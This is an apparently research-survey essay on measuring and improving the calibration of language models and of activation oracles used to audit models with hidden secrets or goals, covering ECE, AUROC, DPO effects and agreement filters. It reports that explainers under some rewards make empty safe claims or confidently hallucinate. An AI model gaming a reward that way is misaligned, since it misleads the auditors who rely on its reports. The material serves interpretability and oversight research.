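Suppose an explainer flatly states that a text is about Korea ($c = 0.9$) and that it quotes a particular chronicle ($c = 0.2$). The score is $1 - (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55$. If the explainer instead wrote that the text "might" quote the chronicle, with a decisiveness of 0.3, the score would rise to 0.9. Unnecessary hedging also lowers the score.

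*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to hedge more accurately. It estimates a model's confidence by sampling more responses and counting how many don't contradict the claim. A high faithfulness score means the wording matches the model's consistency, so an explainer that always gave the same wrong answer without hedging would get a perfect score. To find out whether an explainer's confidence reflects what is in the activation, researchers have to compare that confidence with whether its answers are correct.

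### Measuring confidence against the truth

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence can be read as a probability. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

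AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In this invented example, an explainer gives ten answers and four are right. All four are among the first five.

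| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the first five, 70% for the rest | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 80% for the first five, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.92 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader choose which answers to trust. The numbers in the third row are far too high, but their order is useful. A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can learn to convert 90% to 80% and 70% to 0%, which gives the fourth row. No such conversion can make the first row useful for choosing between answers, because its numbers don't rank them.

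### What preference tuning does to a chat model's confidence

GPT-4 is the best-known early case of a model becoming less calibrated after post-training. Before post-training, the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question closely matched how often that option was correct, and afterwards the match was much worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites GPT-4 as evidence that tuning can damage calibration even while accuracy improves. But post-training has several stages, so comparing the model before and after all of them can't show which stage made calibration worse.

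Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer to isolating preference tuning. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. Chat models were often overconfident.

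They also compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was not.

They attribute this to the training objective. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Under the usual loss for predicting text, lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the average loss from about 0.70 to 0.67. Training on that loss should find this easy improvement, so it tends to produce calibrated models. Preference tuning optimises a different objective, which gives no corresponding incentive to match probability to accuracy.

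This can happen even with a fair judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explainer's samples name "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40% of the time, and that each is the secret word exactly that often. A fair judge rewards each answer with its true probability of being right, 0.6 or 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of "blue" by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, so 92% of samples now name "blue". Sampled answers are right 58% of the time, up from 52%, but 92% of samples now agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time.

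An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fits this account. It compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on Qwen3-4B, using the same correct answers in both. For DPO, the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for maths and trivia questions, an empty string, so the preferences always favoured the correct answer. Even so, DPO made calibration worse, as did reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence. Rejecting empty strings may also have taught the model that any answer is better than none.

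Models may learn a similar lesson from how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. A judge of activation explanations who asks for specific claims and gives no credit for admitted doubt would create the same incentive to guess.

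Further fine-tuning can restore some of the calibration that a model loses in preference tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on Olmo2-7B. The model tuned with DPO had the worst calibration, and a further round of fine-tuning designed to restore calibration gave the lowest error.

### Confidence in words

Most readers see only the text of an answer, not the probabilities behind it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the confidence stated in models' answers, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

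They first asked each model questions without mentioning confidence, and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict how often it would answer each question correctly over 50 attempts. In the Qwen base model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the real success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model wrote when asked for a number. The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The activations therefore contained a good estimate of the model's chance of being right, but the model made little use of it when writing its confidence.

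Asking for the answer and the confidence together caused the directions associated with high accuracy and high stated confidence to become opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as -0.63.

Miao and Ungar corrected much of this miscalibration without retraining. Their method uses the first probe to estimate the model's success rate, then shifts the model's activations along the confidence direction far enough that its stated confidence should match that rate. On maths problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

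They describe chat models as more overconfident than base models, citing *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), a study of rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as part of the evidence. Their own figures are mixed. The chat versions of Llama and Qwen wrote an average confidence of about 88%, while across four sets of questions Llama's base version averaged 45% to 52% and Qwen's averaged 60% to 67%. Mistral's chat version averaged 63%, which is within the range for its base version. The chat and base figures may come from different questions, so this is only a rough comparison.

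The gap between written confidence and accuracy therefore exists before any preference tuning, although later training seems to widen it in some models.

### How a taste for firm wording removes hedges

The formula for the tuned model predicts how much tuning reduces hedging. Suppose an explainer can write the same claim with or without a hedge, and the judge, who sees only the text, always gives the unhedged version a reward 0.4 higher. Tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds of a hedge by $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, whatever the activation is.

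If the explainer originally hedged 80% of its wrong claims and 20% of its right ones, it would now hedge about 7% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones. A reader would see almost no hedges. But the explainer would still be far more likely to hedge a wrong claim than a right one, and someone with access to its output probabilities could use that difference.

A judge with the opposite taste would do no better, because adding "possibly" to nearly every claim also hides which ones are doubtful.

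A reward model can favour both assertive wording and precise-sounding doubt, as the one in He and colleagues' study did. An explainer tuned on its scores might learn to write "I am 87% confident" without any basis for the number.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also reward calibration directly. Miao and Ungar cite one method that fine-tunes models with proper scoring rules and another that uses reinforcement learning. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. One example is

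$$R = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.30.

This reward requires $y$, so someone must know whether the answer is right. This is easy for trivia but rarely possible for activation explainers, except in specially built cases such as the secret-word models. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends training oracles for calibration so that they express uncertainty.

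### Five ways to read an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and colleagues made the first systematic study of confidence in activation oracles. They used the secret-word task, in which 20 copies of a target model have each learned to hint at one word without ever writing it. Each copy processes 100 prompts, such as "Hint me". For each prompt, the oracle receives the copy's activations from the last ten tokens and answers three versions of the question, which gives 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

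The oracle never receives the text, and the text wouldn't help because it doesn't contain the word. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

Two of the four oracles, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, came from earlier work. The third was a community oracle for Gemma-3-27B, and the researchers trained the fourth for Qwen3.6-27B. They compared five measures of confidence:

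- Written number: after answering, the oracle rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Label scoring: the researchers calculate how likely the oracle is to choose each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability of "very high".
- Answer probability: the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- Agreement: the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word.
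- Forced choice: the researchers calculate the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words, rescale these to add up to 1, and take the top word as the answer.

Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC. Agreement uses a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the oracle's probabilities unchanged.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.53 |
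| Label scoring | 0.43, 0.81 | 0.07, 0.78 | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.09, 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.26, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.84 | 0.04, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.06, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.72 | 0.13, 0.89 |
| Forced choice | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.09, 0.92 | 0.13, 0.96 |

The confidence number each oracle wrote was not a useful guide to whether its answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for nearly every sample but was right 21.7% of the time, which explains its ECE of 0.78 and AUROC of 0.50. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher numbers for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

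Label scoring uses nearly the same question but gives a very different result. The oracle's most likely label was again "very high" on almost every sample. The useful information was in the probabilities it gave the other labels, which a reader of its prose would never see. A constant preference for firm wording would produce this pattern, since it would suppress the hedges without removing the differences between them.

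Forced choice also raised accuracy, from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. In nearly all the wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 candidates and instead wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. With forced choice, it picked the hidden word in 32% to 48% of these cases. Even when none of 20 sampled free-text answers named the hidden word, forced choice found it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that generic words take up probability that would otherwise go to the hidden word.

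An oracle's prose can therefore leave out the answer as well as the uncertainty, and a wrong free-text answer is weak evidence that the oracle failed to extract the information.

However, forced choice requires a list that includes the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. The auditor can still use agreement and answer probability to decide which answers to check first.

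### The limits of agreement as a confidence score

Agreement among samples can be read as a probability only at a suitable sampling temperature. A low temperature makes likely answers even more likely, so the samples agree more often. On Gemma-2-9B, lowering the temperature from 1.75 to 0.3 raised ECE from 0.04 to 0.61, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0, depending on the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues could choose a good temperature using five secret words with known answers, and 10 samples gave most of the benefit of 20.

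Preference tuning can concentrate probability much as a low temperature does, as in the "blue" and "green" example. An explainer tuned on ratings might therefore lose one of the few confidence measures that work without a list of answers. Raising the temperature might restore calibration if tuning only concentrated the probabilities and did not change which answers were most likely. Nobody has tested this on an activation explainer.

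A low ECE can also be misleading. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a conversion on half of the Qwen3-8B data, which reduced the ECE of the written number from 0.58 to about 0.01 on the other half. The converted number still didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because it was always close to the oracle's overall accuracy. When they fitted the conversion on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was about 0.22, because some words are much harder to recover than others. For example, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" only 12%.

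All four oracles followed the same training recipe, and every answer was a single word. The results may not hold for a paragraph-long description, where some claims are right and others wrong. An explainer would then need a separate confidence for each claim.

### Did preference tuning cause the overconfidence?

Torrielli and colleagues think the oracles' written confidence reflects the habits of chat models. Each oracle is a chat model with a small set of extra weights learned through supervised training. The chat model has usually had some preference tuning already, but the oracle's own training used no ratings. Their explanation is a conjecture, and the study has no oracle built on a base model to test it.

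Evidence from ordinary models supports part of the conjecture. DPO made the Mistral model less calibrated, and some chat models state higher confidence than their base versions. But Miao and Ungar found that a base model's stated confidence did not track its accuracy, so an oracle built on a base model might also write "100" every time.

The oracle's own training, which didn't include calibration, is another possible cause. When Karvonen and colleagues introduced oracles, they recognised this as a limitation and noted that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low.

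Oracles also have fixed habits unrelated to sounding confident. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. As with the confidence labels, the oracle's probabilities held useful information that a fixed bias kept out of its written answers. Finding such hidden information therefore doesn't show that preference tuning is the cause.

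Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison suggests a way to separate the causes. A researcher could train three oracles on the same data, one from a base model, one from its supervised version and one from its DPO version. All three would then answer the secret-word questions using the same target models' activations. If only the oracle built on the DPO version gave high confidence for wrong answers, preference tuning would be the likely cause. If all three did, the cause would have to be pretraining or the oracle training.

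The choice of target model complicates this comparison, because an oracle usually shares most of its weights with its target and might read the activations less well if it is built on a different version. Repeating the comparison with targets from each of the three versions would show how much the choice matters. Label scoring would also be safer than free text, because a base model may not reply to a question about its confidence.

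An easier test could show whether the chat format contributes to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user provides it. An experimenter could put the oracle's answer in the user's message and ask how likely it is to be right. If the confidence became lower and more useful, the chat format would account for some of the problem.

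Even the full comparison would test only the tuning that an oracle inherits, and not the effect of tuning the oracle itself on ratings.

### When explanations are too vague to be wrong

An explainer can also avoid errors by saying very little. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested did this about half the time. For one question, they asked it whether the target model was uncertain and, if so, about what, and told it to say "not sure" if the answer was no. It often replied "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which is true of almost any maths problem.

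This is different from hedging, although both sound cautious. A hedged explanation such as "Probably 'blue', possibly 'sky'" contains claims that someone can check, with an indication of how far to trust each one. An explainer can say "The model is considering a concept" with complete confidence and nearly always be right, but the reader learns nothing from it.

Vague answers also didn't reliably mean that the oracle was withholding a doubtful guess. Even when a problem contained all the necessary facts, the oracle reported that the target model lacked information 59% of the time. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, notes that oracles confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific. Tuning on the preferences of a judge who simply prefers specific answers could therefore replace vague answers with false ones.

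Rewarding calibration alone could have the opposite effect, because an explainer that can choose what to claim will learn to make safe, empty statements. Under the scoring rule above, an explainer earns 0.76 on average for a specific claim that it honestly gives a 60% chance of being true, but 0.98 for a vague claim with a 98% chance. Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar when a judge checked their NLA's claims throughout training. The secret-word task avoids this problem because the question fixes how specific the answer must be.

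Multiple-choice questions have the same effect. When Jakkli and colleagues offered four possible reasons for a change in the target model's reasoning, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text at that point. The gap could easily be due to chance because there were only 15 questions, but the much larger forced-choice experiment showed a difference in the same direction.

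Better supervised data can reduce both vagueness and hallucination. In Bauer and colleagues' experiments, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6% after an initial dip. Over the whole recipe, the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Giving the oracle activations from more tokens also reduced hallucinations. On questions about why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the final token and 2.10 with those from the last 50. Some guessing therefore seems to come from giving the oracle too little information, and changing how it writes would not fix that.

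### Letting the explainer stay silent

Developers can also filter out doubtful answers after training. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. With it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of questions had an answer.

That is a large improvement for an auditor who would otherwise act on false claims. But the filter also discarded roughly three in five right answers, reducing them from 46.6% to about 18% of the original total. A lower threshold would keep more answers, both right and wrong.

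Agreement between repeated samples can't reveal an error that the explainer makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what number a model was about to produce, the oracle answered "10" for arithmetic problems whose real answers ranged from -8369 to 2408. Repeated samples might well have agreed on "10", and the filter would then have accepted it as reliable.

Mode collapse, which Bauer and colleagues often saw when they tried DPO, would make this failure much more common. A collapsed explainer gives almost the same answer every time, whatever the activation contains. Anyone using agreement between answers to judge a tuned explainer should therefore also swap in activations from unrelated texts. If the answer stays the same and agreement stays as high, the agreement is no reason to trust the answer.
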